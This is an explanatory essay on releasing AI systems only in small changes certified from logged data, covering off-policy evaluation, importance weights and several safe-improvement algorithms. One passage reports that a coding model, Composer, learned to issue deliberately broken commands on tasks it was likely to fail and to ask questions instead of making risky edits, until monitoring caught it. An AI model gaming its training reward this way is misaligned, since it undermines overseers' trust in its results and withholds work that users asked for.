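# Releasing AI only in small, checkable changes: the safety case and the competitive costs

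## The rule and how past records can check a change

AI systems such as chatbots, recommendation engines and self-driving software go through many versions, and each time someone has to decide whether the new version is fit to replace the old one. One strict rule comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies systems which learn from the results of their own actions. Under this rule, developers release a new version only if it differs so little from the current one that they can use records of past behaviour to show it is no worse. No leading AI developer follows the rule strictly, though several follow parts of it.

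The theory behind the rule is called safe policy improvement. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes it as adopting a new policy only after certifying, with high probability, that it outperforms a baseline. A policy is the rule, fixed or random, by which a system chooses what to do in each situation. A released language model is a policy because it turns the conversation so far into a reply. The baseline is the system now in use. Formal versions often add a small allowance, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, so a policy that falls very slightly short of the baseline can still pass, and "no worse" is a fair summary of the requirement.

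The certificate has to come from logged behaviour, meaning records of what the baseline did in real use, in which situations, and with what result. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how a different policy would perform. A release gate, meaning any test that a new version must pass before it replaces the baseline, can also use other evidence. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), written at the streaming company Spotify, describes a gate that uses scores on prepared tasks and has three outcomes: ship the change, kill it, or send it to an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random share of users and compares the results.

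The appeal of the strict rule is easiest to see in medicine. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a hospital should not deploy a treatment policy learned from its records unless someone can certify, with a stated level of confidence, that the policy improves on the status quo. This check exposes no patient to an untested policy because it uses records of treatments doctors have already given. Each release then produces the records for the next check. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm around this cycle and tried it on simulated marketing. Small steps also have theoretical support. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, proved that if every update stays within a defined neighbourhood of the current policy, performance improves at each update and the sequence converges.

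Skipping the check can let a harmful change through. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system that turns experts' past decisions into rules for handling waybills, the documents that travel with freight. Its developers once committed a redesign based on intuition, without first measuring it against a fixed benchmark, and accuracy fell by 9 to 11 percentage points.

Each release supplies records for the next check, but those records show only how the released version behaved, not how the old version would have done over the same weeks. Schultzberg shows that if a team ships or kills changes on test scores alone, it stops measuring whether good scores still go with good results among users, so it cannot detect a drift in that relationship. The proposed remedy is to send a random fraction of the changes that would have passed to a live experiment anyway. This modestly breaches the strict rule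 in order to keep the evidence behind it reliable.

### Small in training, in behaviour and in exposure

A developer may call a change small because little changed in training, because the new version's outputs differ little from the old version's, or because few users receive it. The rule is about outputs, because records of the old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

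A small amount of training can change a model's behaviour a lot. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a cycle much like the rule. Cursor collects users' reactions to the live version of its Composer model, uses them to adjust the model, tests for regressions and releases the result, as often as every five hours. Each step is short and uses records of the version just before it. Even so, Composer came to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those examples instead of penalising them. It also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The team caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the rate of edits would have dropped steeply over a series of updates, each involving only a little training.

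In a staged rollout, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users first and widens its use if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a bad version can reach, however novel the version is. But the first users are still trying a system with no evidence behind it from real use, which the rule forbids. A developer can combine staged rollout with checks against past records. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Horizon, a platform that decides, among other things, when to send users a notification. Horizon estimates the value of a new policy from the old system's logs and uses the estimates to determine which policies merit an online test. A policy that passes this check goes to a fraction of traffic and then retrains daily on the data it generates. New policies there start out about level with the old system and pull ahead later, as their own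 data replaces the old system's, so the gains came from records that did not exist when the policies were selected for online testing.

OpenAI's "iterative deployment" resembles the rule but is much broader. *How we think about safety and alignment* gives it several purposes, including learning about safety and misuse from real use, giving society time to adapt, and putting the benefits of AI into people's hands. A model very different from its predecessor can serve all of these, and the principle does not require proof from logs before release. The document also cautions that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, which casts doubt on the inference the rule depends on. OpenAI comes closer to the rule when it uses a candidate model to replay past conversations before release.

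### Reweighting what the old system did

The simplest way to use old records is to replay them. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of the advertising system in Microsoft's Bing search engine, gives the example of an image classifier. A developer can run a new classifier on stored pictures and count its errors, because a picture's correct label does not depend on which classifier is used. Replay fails when the result depends on how someone responds to the system's choice. If the old version showed one advertisement and the new version would have shown another, the log does not show what the user would have clicked.

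Reweighting gets round this by exploiting randomness in the old system. Suppose a clinical trial gave treatment A to half its patients and treatment B to the other half, at random. To estimate the success rate if 80% of patients had received A, nobody needs a new trial. It is enough to count the success rate of group A four-fifths and that of group B one-fifth. Importance weights extend this to whole sequences of choices. For each recorded interaction the calculation goes like this:

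1. At every step, take the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, and divide it by the probability that the old policy had of choosing it.
2. Multiply these ratios over all the steps. The product is the importance weight: how much more or less likely the new policy is than the old one to have produced that sequence of actions.
3. Multiply the result of the interaction (a sale, a solved problem, a rating) by the weight.
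4. Average over all the records.

If p_old(t) and p_new(t) are the two policies' probabilities for the action recorded at step t, the weight of a record with T steps is

w = [p_new(1) / p_old(1)] × [p_new(2) / p_old(2)] × … × [p_new(T) / p_old(T)]

and the estimate for the new policy is the average of w times the result. The user's reactions have probabilities too, but given what the system has done they are the same under either policy, so they cancel out of the ratio. The developer needs no model of the user at all, which is the great attraction of the method.

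Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, note that an estimate from past records is right on average only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. Coverage is the extent to which the records include the situations and actions that the new policy would produce. Where coverage is missing altogether and results are never scored below zero, Thomas and colleagues prove that the estimate cannot, on average, exceed the new policy's true value. In effect, the calculation gives an untried action a score of zero. A release check based on this estimate stays safe because it errs against the new policy, but it also gives a customer-service program no credit for learning to process refunds if the old program never processed one.

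The Bing study shows that the method can work well within its limits. Its engineers randomly varied a threshold that controls which advertisements appear prominently on the results page, mostly between about half and one and three-quarters times its usual value, and logged 22 million result pages over five weeks. They used those records to estimate how lowering the threshold by about 18% would affect the number of advertisements shown, clicks and revenue. The estimates closely matched the results from a second group of pages on which they had actually lowered it. The randomisation led to slightly more advertisements per page, with no significant difference in clicks or revenue. But the confidence intervals, the ranges within which the true value probably lies, widened sharply for thresholds outside those the engineers had tried.

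*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* also distinguishes two causes of a wide interval. If there are too few records, collecting more of the same kind will narrow it. If the old system seldom did what the new one would do, more of the same records will hardly help, and the old system has to vary its behavior more. The second case is harder for the release rule, because the records come from a baseline that a developer has usually tuned to do what it already does best. Steier calls coverage "the gatekeeper" and advises against deploying where it is poor until someone can collect more data.

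### A worked example

Between full coverage and none there are degrees, and the usual gauge is effective sample size: the number of ordinary records that would carry as much information as the reweighted ones. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, give the standard definition, which comes to

effective sample size ≈ n / (mean squared weight)

where n is the number of records. The weights always average 1, given coverage. If the two policies are identical, every weight is exactly 1, the mean squared weight is 1 and all n records count in full. As the policies move apart the weights spread out, their squares grow, and the estimate comes to depend on a few heavy records.

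Imagine an assistant that works through a task in steps, and that may stop at any step to ask the user a question. The old version asks with probability 0.1 at each step. The new one asks with probability 0.2. The developer has one million records of the old version. On a step where the old version asked, the ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2. On a step where it did not, the ratio is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The mean squared ratio for a single step is then

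0.1 × 2² + 0.9 × (0.8/0.9)² = 0.4 + 0.711 = 1.111, or 10/9.

When the steps are independent, their mean squared weights multiply, so the mean squared weight over T steps is (10/9)^T and the effective sample size is n × 0.9^T. The table also includes a timid version, which asks with probability 0.11, and a bold one, which asks with probability 0.5.

| New probability of asking | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
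|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 989,000 | 946,000 | 895,000 |
| 0.2 | 349,000 | 5,150 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 37 | below 1 | below 1 |

One million records thus count as only 27 when the new version doubles a modest probability and the task takes a hundred steps. This is because the records' weights are very uneven. A typical hundred-step record of the old version contains ten questions and has a weight of about 0.03. A record with twenty questions, which is typical of the new version, has a weight of about 85, but only about 1,200 of the million records contain exactly twenty.

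To reach a verdict, a release gate subtracts a safety margin from the estimate. Metelli and colleagues derive one such margin, which depends on the effective sample size instead of n. For results scored from 0 to 1 and 95% confidence, the margin is √(19 / effective sample size). With the new version at 0.2, the margin is 0.7 percentage points at 10 steps, 6 points at 50 and 85 points at 100. Tighter margins exist, but they also depend on how widely the weights spread.

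Suppose that a ten-step task succeeds exactly when the assistant asks at least one question. The baseline succeeds 65% of the time. The timid version succeeds 69% of the time and passes, because the gate subtracts less than half a point. The version at 0.2 succeeds 89% of the time and also passes. The bold version has the highest success rate, 99.9%, but it fails because the gate subtracts 72 points, leaving a guaranteed success rate of about 28%. A developer who already knew that one question was enough could sort the old records by whether the assistant had asked one and see that the bold version was better. The general method works without that knowledge.

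### Longer tasks and language models

Some of this is an artefact of one pessimistic formula. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that in fairly general conditions an accurate estimate needs about e to the power D records, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. By that measure, a million records of the assistant would support an estimate over roughly 300 steps for the version at 0.2 and about 27 steps for the version at 0.5. A good estimate therefore needs fewer records than a certificate. But D grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of records needed still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

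*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the basic estimate grows exponentially with the number of steps, at a rate that depends partly on the distance between the two policies. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights to steady the estimate, but *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) shows that it too can need exponentially many records. The problem may also be hard to detect from the records, since those with the largest weights are the most likely to be missing. Thomas and colleagues report a 20-step test problem in which a weighted result could in principle reach about 2.5 billion, while the largest among 100,000 records was about 316.

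*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by weighting each situation by how often the new policy would reach it relative to the old, instead of weighting whole sequences. In the paper's example, a system moves around a circle, mostly clockwise under the old policy and mostly anticlockwise under the new one. The two policies produce very different sequences, but both visit every point equally often, so the weights don't grow more extreme as the sequences get longer. The method depends on situations recurring, and in a long conversation they mostly don't, because after a few exchanges no other user has produced the same history. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) treats the extreme case, in which every history counts as a separate situation, and derives a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate.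 Only extra knowledge about how situations resemble one another can reduce that bound.

Language models are close to that extreme. They produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token is a step. A reply's weight is the product of its token ratios, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that over the long traces of a model working as an agent, small differences per token can compound until the weights span several orders of magnitude. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes the same sensitivity, with a few samples dominating each estimate. The usual remedy is to cap or discard the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it. As a rough calculation, if the mean squared ratio were only 1.01 per token, a million records of thousand-token replies would have an effective sample size of about 48.

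Real differences can be larger than that, and they arise quickly. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effective sample size of individual tokens while training Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with text from an out-of-date copy of the model. By the eleventh training step it had fallen below half the nominal number. The loss compounds over a whole reply, although most tokens kept a ratio near 1 and the change was concentrated in a few of them. Eleven steps is very little training, but by this measure the model's behaviour had already changed a lot.

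Several researchers have therefore given up whole-sequence weights for language models, but each replacement depends on an assumption. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, match old and new replies by meaning and correct automatic scores with a small set of human labels, partly because outsiders often cannot obtain a commercial model's probabilities. The matching has to capture whatever made the replies good or bad. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a simulator on the logs and runs the new agent inside it, so the evaluation is only as accurate as the simulator. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) keeps the weights but evaluates a health coach one turn at a time, by its choice of tool and style, and does not claim an unbiased value for long conversations. For the bigger decision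 of which family of models to use, *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) concludes that a developer would still need a live randomised trial.

Gates that rely on past records thus favour policies close to the baseline because of the arithmetic, whatever the merits of the change. Some algorithms make this preference explicit. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes one that keeps to the baseline's behaviour wherever the records contain fewer than a set number of instances of an action in a situation. *Policy Learning with Abstention* describes a method that lets the new policy abstain in uncertain cases and uses the baseline's choice instead. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, this method kept the rate of mistaken approvals at or below 5%.

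Other kinds of gates have drawbacks too. After the redesign that went wrong, *Trace2Policy* tested a gate that blocked regressions in its freight system. On 139 unseen waybills, the gate did not change how accurately the system chose an action, and it lowered the accuracy of the system's categories by about five points. The team switched it off for deployment. The test was small, and the gate used benchmark scores instead of reweighted logs, but a careful team still concluded that the check did more harm than good.

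### Three objections

The rule may lock in a flawed system, because a version different enough from the baseline to correct the flaw may be too different to check against the baseline's records. It may also delay useful capabilities, since a developer has to reach a better version through many small releases or wait for records that only a larger change would produce. Developers may drop or evade the rule when rivals move faster, because those that follow it lose users to competitors while they wait.

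## A marketing system that released only statistically supported improvements

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turned the strict rule into a working algorithm. The algorithm takes records of past behaviour and returns either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found", in which case the old policy stays in use. The paper tested it on two standard toy problems and on a simulation of online advertising based on a large company's data.

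The user sets a performance floor and an error rate. The floor is the lowest average result that a new policy may have, normally the current policy's average. The error rate is the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a policy whose true average is below the floor. Thomas and colleagues used 5%. Because the floor applies to the average, a policy can pass while serving some people worse than before.

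A search for a better policy considers many candidates, and if the algorithm tested them all, some bad ones would pass by luck. With just two candidates and a 5% error rate for each, the probability of a mistake can reach 10%. The algorithm therefore uses one fifth of the records to choose a single candidate and tests it once on the other four fifths. It returns the candidate if the test shows with 95% confidence that the candidate's average is at or above the floor.

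The search also takes the coming test into account. Using its fifth of the records, the algorithm predicts the lower bound each candidate would get on the larger set, then picks the best performer among those it expects to pass. It therefore chooses a modest policy that the records can support over a much better one that they can't. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) applies a similar idea to buses on flexible routes. It learns a lower bound on performance from real operating data, picks the policy that maximises this bound, and decides whether to deploy it by comparison with a baseline.

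### Three ways to compute the lower bound

The algorithm estimates the candidate's performance by averaging the reweighted test results, then subtracts a margin to allow for chance. Its three versions differ in the size of that margin.

The strictest version uses a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. It first reduces every reweighted result above a cap c to c, so that a few enormous weights cannot dominate. The lower bound is then

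average − s × √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where n is the number of test records, δ is the error rate, and s is the standard deviation of the capped results. Capping can only lower the estimate, so any distortion counts against the new policy. The bound is severe when records are few. Out of 50 records, 40 go to the test, and the last term alone then subtracts at least 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 900 records and the same cap it subtracts about 0.01.

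Student's t-test subtracts less because it assumes that the average follows a bell curve. This assumption is reasonable with many records. With fewer, the occasional huge weight usually makes the t-test too cautious, though this isn't guaranteed. The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the records, measures how much the average varies between them, and corrects for skew. Its error rate can exceed the one the user chose, but medical researchers routinely rely on it.

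To compare the three bounds, Thomas and colleagues drew random numbers with a long upper tail, like that of weighted results, and computed each bound 100,000 times at a range of sample sizes. The concentration inequality was never wrong. The t-test's error rate rose towards 5% as the samples grew, and the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. For a user who accepts a 5% risk, the concentration inequality is stricter than necessary and rejects more good policies as a result. Thomas and colleagues call only the strictest version "safe" and the other two "semi-safe".

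### Blending the old policy with the new

When records are scarce, the search tends to find a candidate that suits its own fifth of them by luck and then fails on the rest. Thomas and colleagues reduce this risk by searching only among mixed policies, each a blend of the old policy and a new one:

P_mixed(action) = α × P_new(action) + (1 − α) × P_old(action)

The weight α limits how far the candidate can move from the old policy. If the old policy takes some action with probability 0.4 and the weight is 0.5, the candidate's probability of taking it must fall between 0.2, if the new policy never takes it, and 0.7, if the new policy always does. The algorithm sets α by cross-validation. It repeatedly fits a candidate to part of the search records, checks it on the rest, and keeps the weight that works best.

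Blending also limits the importance weights. In this example the ratio for the action can't fall below 0.5 or rise above 1.75. But the ratios from ten such steps can still multiply to a weight of about 270, so blending helps much more with short tasks than with long ones.

The algorithm used cross-validation only until the first new policy passed. After that, cross-validation added a lot of computing time and improved little. The algorithm therefore doesn't permanently require small changes. After the first release, only the difficulty of passing the test keeps candidates close to what the records show.

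### Daedalus and the advantage of several steps

Daedalus is the repeated version, which the authors named after the mythical craftsman who urged his son Icarus to be careful. It works as follows:

1. Run the best approved policy for a fixed number of trajectories, each a record of one complete run.
2. Put a fifth of the new trajectories in the search set and the rest in the test set.
3. Search for a candidate and test it once.
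4. If it passes, and the search records suggest that it beats every policy approved so far, add it to the approved list and empty the test set.
5. Return to step 1.

In the experiments, the floor stayed at the estimated performance of the original policy. This protects against bio-creep, the gradual decline that can occur when each update has to match only the one before it. But it is weaker than the strict rule because each release is certified only against the original policy. The comparison with the version it replaces is a best guess, so a release could perform worse than that version. A user who wants the strict rule can raise the floor after each release.

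Releasing a change in several small steps can provide more evidence from the same number of records than releasing it in one large step. In the example of the assistant that may stop to ask a question at each of ten steps, the old version asks with probability 0.1. A million records from that version count as only 37 for judging a version that asks with probability 0.5. If the developer instead collects half a million records, releases a version that asks with probability 0.2, and collects the other half million from that version, the combined records count as about 5,800. The safety margin then falls from 72 percentage points to about 6, and the 0.5 version passes easily, even if the developer raises the floor to the intermediate version's 89% success rate.

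Thomas and colleagues saw the same effect in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With 200 trajectories and either of the two looser bounds, a single step reached an average score of about 0.6 out of 1. Daedalus, working in batches of 50, reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Each release produced trajectories from better parts of the problem, which gave tighter bounds on even better policies. This partly answers the objection that small releases delay progress. The advantage applies to developers with few records, since a single step from 5,000 trajectories reached an optimal policy under all three bounds.

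### What the tests found

The single-step Mountain Car test shows how long a developer may have to wait. With 50 trajectories, the strictest bound allowed no policy change in any of 100 trials. Improvements could be approved under that bound with 900 trajectories, and cross-validation cut that to 400. With the bootstrap, in the repeated version of the test, they could be approved with as few as 50. Most of the delay under the strictest bound therefore came from how the bound was computed, and a developer can shorten it by accepting an assumption that is usually nearly true.

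In the gridworld test, a program crossed a four-by-four grid from one corner to the opposite corner and lost a point for every move. The starting policy was hand-made and decent, with room to improve. Conservative policy iteration, an earlier method with a proof of steady improvement, would have needed more trajectories to make one change than the whole experiment covered.

The advertising test used data from one of the twenty largest US companies by revenue. The policy chose which advertisement to show each visitor to a web page. Daedalus also improved on the starting policy in this test, but the strictest bound needed so many records that the researchers increased the batch size from 50 to 500 to keep the computing time manageable. They measured each policy's performance by simulating 20,000 episodes, so the test shows that the method works with a realistic amount of data, but not how real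 customers would have responded.

The algorithm never approved a policy below the floor in the gridworld or advertising tests. In Mountain Car, it approved one less than 0.6% of the time, below the allowed 5%. The advertising result is weak evidence because each version had only ten trials. Even if the true error rate were 5%, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no errors in ten trials.

The repeated runs all used a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps its old test records instead of discarding them after each release. The test set grows with every round, which makes improvements much easier to confirm. But records that helped decide one release also influence which candidate comes next and then help judge it, which can bias the test. Even with the strictest bound, the formal guarantee covers Daedalus2 only up to its first change of policy. The authors expected the bound to be conservative enough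 to outweigh this bias, and the low error rates are consistent with that.

### Errors over many rounds, and a changing world

The 2015 paper stated that the probability of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds was at most twice the error rate for a single round. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to k times the error rate. At 5% per round, that limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. If the rounds were independent, the probability would be about 64%, but Thomas leaves open whether this lower figure applies, because the rounds share search records. Cursor, which updates its coding model as often as every five hours, could complete 20 rounds in about four days.

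A developer can divide the error allowance equally among the planned rounds, so a 5% total over 20 rounds allows 0.25% for each test. Using a bell-curve approximation, a test at 0.25% needs nearly three times as many records as one at 5% for the same safety margin. This need for more data offsets part of what frequent small releases gain from fresher and more relevant records.

The guarantees also assume that the same kinds of visitors will keep arriving and will respond to the same advertisements in the same way. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are only approximate where this fails, and they note that advertisers commonly retrain their systems every day because behaviour shifts. These shifts are a particular problem for the strictest bound, because a product with little traffic may need months to collect enough records for it, and by then the oldest records no longer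 reflect how customers behave.

### Adding predictions to the records

Importance weights make it hard to approve a policy that differs much from the baseline. Doubly robust estimation eases this by adding a model that predicts results. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiang and Li, extends the method from single decisions to sequences of them. For a single decision, each record contributes

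predicted result of the new policy + weight × (actual result − predicted result of the recorded action)

Suppose a record has a weight of 5 and a result of 0.7, and the model predicted 0.6. Ordinary reweighting gives this record a value of 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. The doubly robust formula starts from the model's prediction and adds only 5 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.5, so large weights add much less noise when the predictions are good. The estimate is still right on average when the predictions are poor, provided that the developer knows the old policy's exact probabilities and fits the model to separate records. But poor predictions can leave the estimate as noisy as ordinary reweighting does, and even perfect predictions cannot remove the noise from chance events in the environment.

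Jiang and Li tested this in a release gate for a 100-step version of Mountain Car, where the old policy acted at random. The doubly robust gate could approve policies very different from the old one, which ordinary reweighting could not, and it gained much more. To check whether it would also let bad policies through, they deliberately trained candidates to perform badly. At the same confidence setting, the doubly robust gate was about as safe as the ordinary one. Both gates used a bell-curve approximation, because strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice.

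*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N replies to a prompt and a scoring program picks one. N = 1 leaves the baseline unchanged, and a larger N moves further from it. A company that rents a model often can't see the probabilities behind its replies, but it doesn't need them here, because a reply's weight depends only on how its score ranks among other replies from the same model. The weight cannot exceed N, however long the reply is. With N = 16 and replies that rarely repeat, a million records would count as about 121,000, whereas multiplying ratios token by token can make a million long replies count as only a few dozen.

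The gate chooses the N with the highest lower bound on improvement, and returns to N = 1 if no bound is above zero. This guards against a problem seen on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the scores of the chosen replies kept rising with N while their accuracy peaked and then fell. The guarantee is approximate, and becomes accurate only with many records. The method also limits what a developer can change, because the new system picks among replies that the old model already writes and so cannot remove a flaw present in all of them.

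### Copying the baseline where records are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) does not use importance weights. The new policy copies the baseline wherever an action has fewer records than a set threshold, and everywhere else it can switch completely to whatever looks best. A release can therefore change a lot at once, as long as the changes are made where records are plentiful. Task length also matters less than it does with importance weights, because the possible shortfall grows only roughly in proportion to it.

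Baseline bootstrapping was run 100,000 times in a five-by-five grid where moves sometimes go in the wrong direction, and was assessed on the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning from the records sometimes produced disastrous policies even with large datasets, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice. Baseline bootstrapping performed at least as well as the baseline, except for slight shortfalls with very few records and a low threshold. The 2015 algorithm was also nearly safe but improved less.

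The proof contributes little to this record. The paper gives a formula for how many examples of an action make fallback unnecessary. Staying within 0.1 of the baseline in that grid with 95% confidence would take about 8 million examples of every action in every square, but the experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20 examples. One variant, which may reduce the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it, has no safety guarantee. It was still safer than the guaranteed version in most tests and usually performed better.

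Results on randomly generated problems bear on the objection about locking in a flawed system. Only the baseline bootstrapping methods avoided serious losses when the baseline was strong. When it was poor, ordinary learning improved on it safely and bootstrapping was needlessly slow on small datasets, which suggests that a developer should relax the requirement for statistical support when the current system is known to be bad.

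The theory applies only when the list of situations is finite, the baseline's exact probabilities are known, and the baseline itself produced the records. Laroche and colleagues replaced counts of identical situations with a measure of similarity for a simulated helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously. A language model would need a similar measure because long conversations rarely repeat, and the check would be only as reliable as that measure.

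The baseline's probabilities can also be hard to obtain. Doctors, for instance, can't say exactly how likely they are to choose each treatment. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* notes that a developer can estimate the baseline from the records instead. But *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) found that baseline bootstrapping does significantly worse with an estimated baseline. The method proposed in that paper changes only decisions that have plenty of records and a clear advantage, and leaves every other decision to whoever made it before. A clinician can review the resulting short list of changes, but the new policy still needs a separate check, by a silent trial or by off-policy evaluation.

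*Policy Learning with Abstention* compares its own method, which also returns to the baseline when uncertain, with two versions of the 2015 algorithm. In simulations with 1,000 or more records, the newer method approved improvements more often and gained more from them. With 500 or fewer, a simpler method that never abstains did better. These tests involved a single choice between two treatments, which is much easier than a long sequence of decisions.

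### Checking a candidate at any time

An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. A team that recalculates it every day and releases as soon as the candidate passes will make more mistakes than the stated error rate allows. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) solves this with a series of intervals. The probability that any of them misses the true value stays below a chosen limit.

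In this method, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against a proposed value for the new policy's performance. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the probability that the gambler's money ever grows 100-fold is at most 1%. So if the money does grow 100-fold, the team can rule out that value at 99% confidence, no matter when that happens.

For a release gate, the team applies this to the difference between the candidate and the current policy. The candidate stays in a staging area while the current policy serves users and collects records. Once the interval lies entirely above zero, the candidate replaces the current policy. If the interval falls entirely below zero, the team discards the candidate. In a test that treated the recognition of handwritten digits as a series of decisions, the candidate was better by about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate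 needed 657 logged decisions to establish this at 99% confidence, while a live A/B test needed 440, half of them made by the candidate. In this test, never exposing users to an unproven system required about 50% more data.

The candidate in that test was fairly close to the baseline, and the baseline chose at random often enough to keep every weight at or below 100. The method requires a limit on the weights, and it assumes single decisions, known probabilities, and independent records from an unchanging population. It also solves only part of the problem in the 2017 correction. A team can check one candidate as often as it likes, but each additional candidate adds another chance of error.

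### A gate with two stages

Steier proposes a coverage stage, separate from the verdict, to check whether the records can support one. It examines three measures at every step of the task and stops the release if any of them fails. In Steier's worked example, a policy that moves at random in a ten-by-ten grid supplies 5,000 runs of 30 steps each, and an algorithm learns a better policy from them.

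| Measure | Required | With 5,000 random runs | After 200 further runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest effective sample size | at least 200 | 74 | 312 |
| Weight that 99% of records do not exceed | at most 30 | 115 | 21 |
| Leverage that 95% of records do not exceed | at most 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

Leverage is high when an estimate depends on a few unusual records. The weights compare how often the two policies reach the same situation and take the same action, which avoids multiplying ratios over a whole sequence. But the developer needs a learned model of the environment to simulate which situations the candidate would reach, and errors in that model can make the gate's decision wrong. Steier describes the thresholds as practical defaults that should be tightened when more is at stake.

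The 200 further runs helped so much because the candidate itself produced them, with some random moves added. Collecting data this way is efficient, but it puts a policy into use before it has passed the gate, which the strict rule forbids. That harms nobody in a grid, but in a hospital it would mean treating patients with a policy whose safety was still in question.

A candidate with enough coverage then needs a certificate, a calculated limit on how far its performance could fall short of the best possible policy. *Policy Certificates* (2018) introduced the idea for problems with few enough situations to list, and left continuous problems to future work. In Steier's example, the certificate is 0.12 and the tolerance is 0.15, so the candidate passes. But the certificate doesn't show whether the candidate is better than the current policy. If the current policy were already within 0.05 of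 the best possible, a candidate could pass both stages and still be worse.

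## What it costs never to fall below the current system

Old records give no evidence about an option that the current system has never tried. The company has to try it in live use, and results may get worse for a while. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) calculates how much more slowly a company learns when it insists on staying close to its current performance throughout.

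One example is a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns money from clicks on its website. Its engineers have refined the landing page for years, but its manager suspects that other designs would earn more. The company needs cash to operate and can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. A standard learning algorithm experiments wildly at first and might exceed that limit before finding a better page.

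This is a multi-armed bandit problem. In each round a learner picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. Its regret is how much more it would have earned by picking the best arm every time. If the best page earns 0.9 per visit on average and the current one earns 0.7, keeping the current page adds 200 to the regret every 1,000 visits. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

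Wu and colleagues add a floor:

total expected reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t, for every t

Here μ₀ is the baseline's average reward and α is the share of it that the company is willing to lose, 0.1 for Zonlex. The total uses the true average of each arm picked, so bad luck alone does not count as a breach. The algorithm stays at or above the floor with a high probability, which the user chooses. The floor applies to a running total, so a surplus from earlier rounds can offset a bad trial later. The strict release rule is harsher because it allows little or no loss and applies to each new version.

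### Saving up for trials

The learner's budget is its total reward so far minus the floor. Each round with the baseline adds αμ₀ to the budget. Each round with an arm whose average reward is μ changes it by μ − (1 − α)μ₀ on average, so the budget shrinks if μ is below (1 − α)μ₀, the floor for one round.

The algorithm, Conservative UCB, builds on a standard method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", which keeps a range of plausible values for each arm. In each round it works as follows:

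1. Find the arm whose plausible range reaches highest. Arms with few trials have wide ranges, so this favours the unfamiliar.
2. Calculate the lowest plausible budget after picking that arm.
3. If this is zero or more, pick the arm. Otherwise use the baseline.
4. Record the reward and update the range.

Suppose the baseline earns 0.7 per round and a trial may earn nothing. With α at 0.05, each baseline round adds 0.035 to the budget and a worthless trial removes 0.665. The learner needs 19 baseline rounds to offset one such trial, so it can run one trial in every 20 rounds. With α at 0.01, a baseline round adds only 0.007 and a worthless trial removes 0.693, which allows one trial in 100. With α at zero, baseline rounds add nothing, so the learner can never run its first trial.

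Trials use up less slack as evidence comes in. Once the data show with high confidence that an arm earns at least 0.6, another trial of it at α = 0.05 uses up 0.065, which takes about two baseline rounds to build up. An arm that reliably earns 0.665 or more uses up none. Most of the waiting therefore comes early, when there is the least evidence.

### The price of the floor

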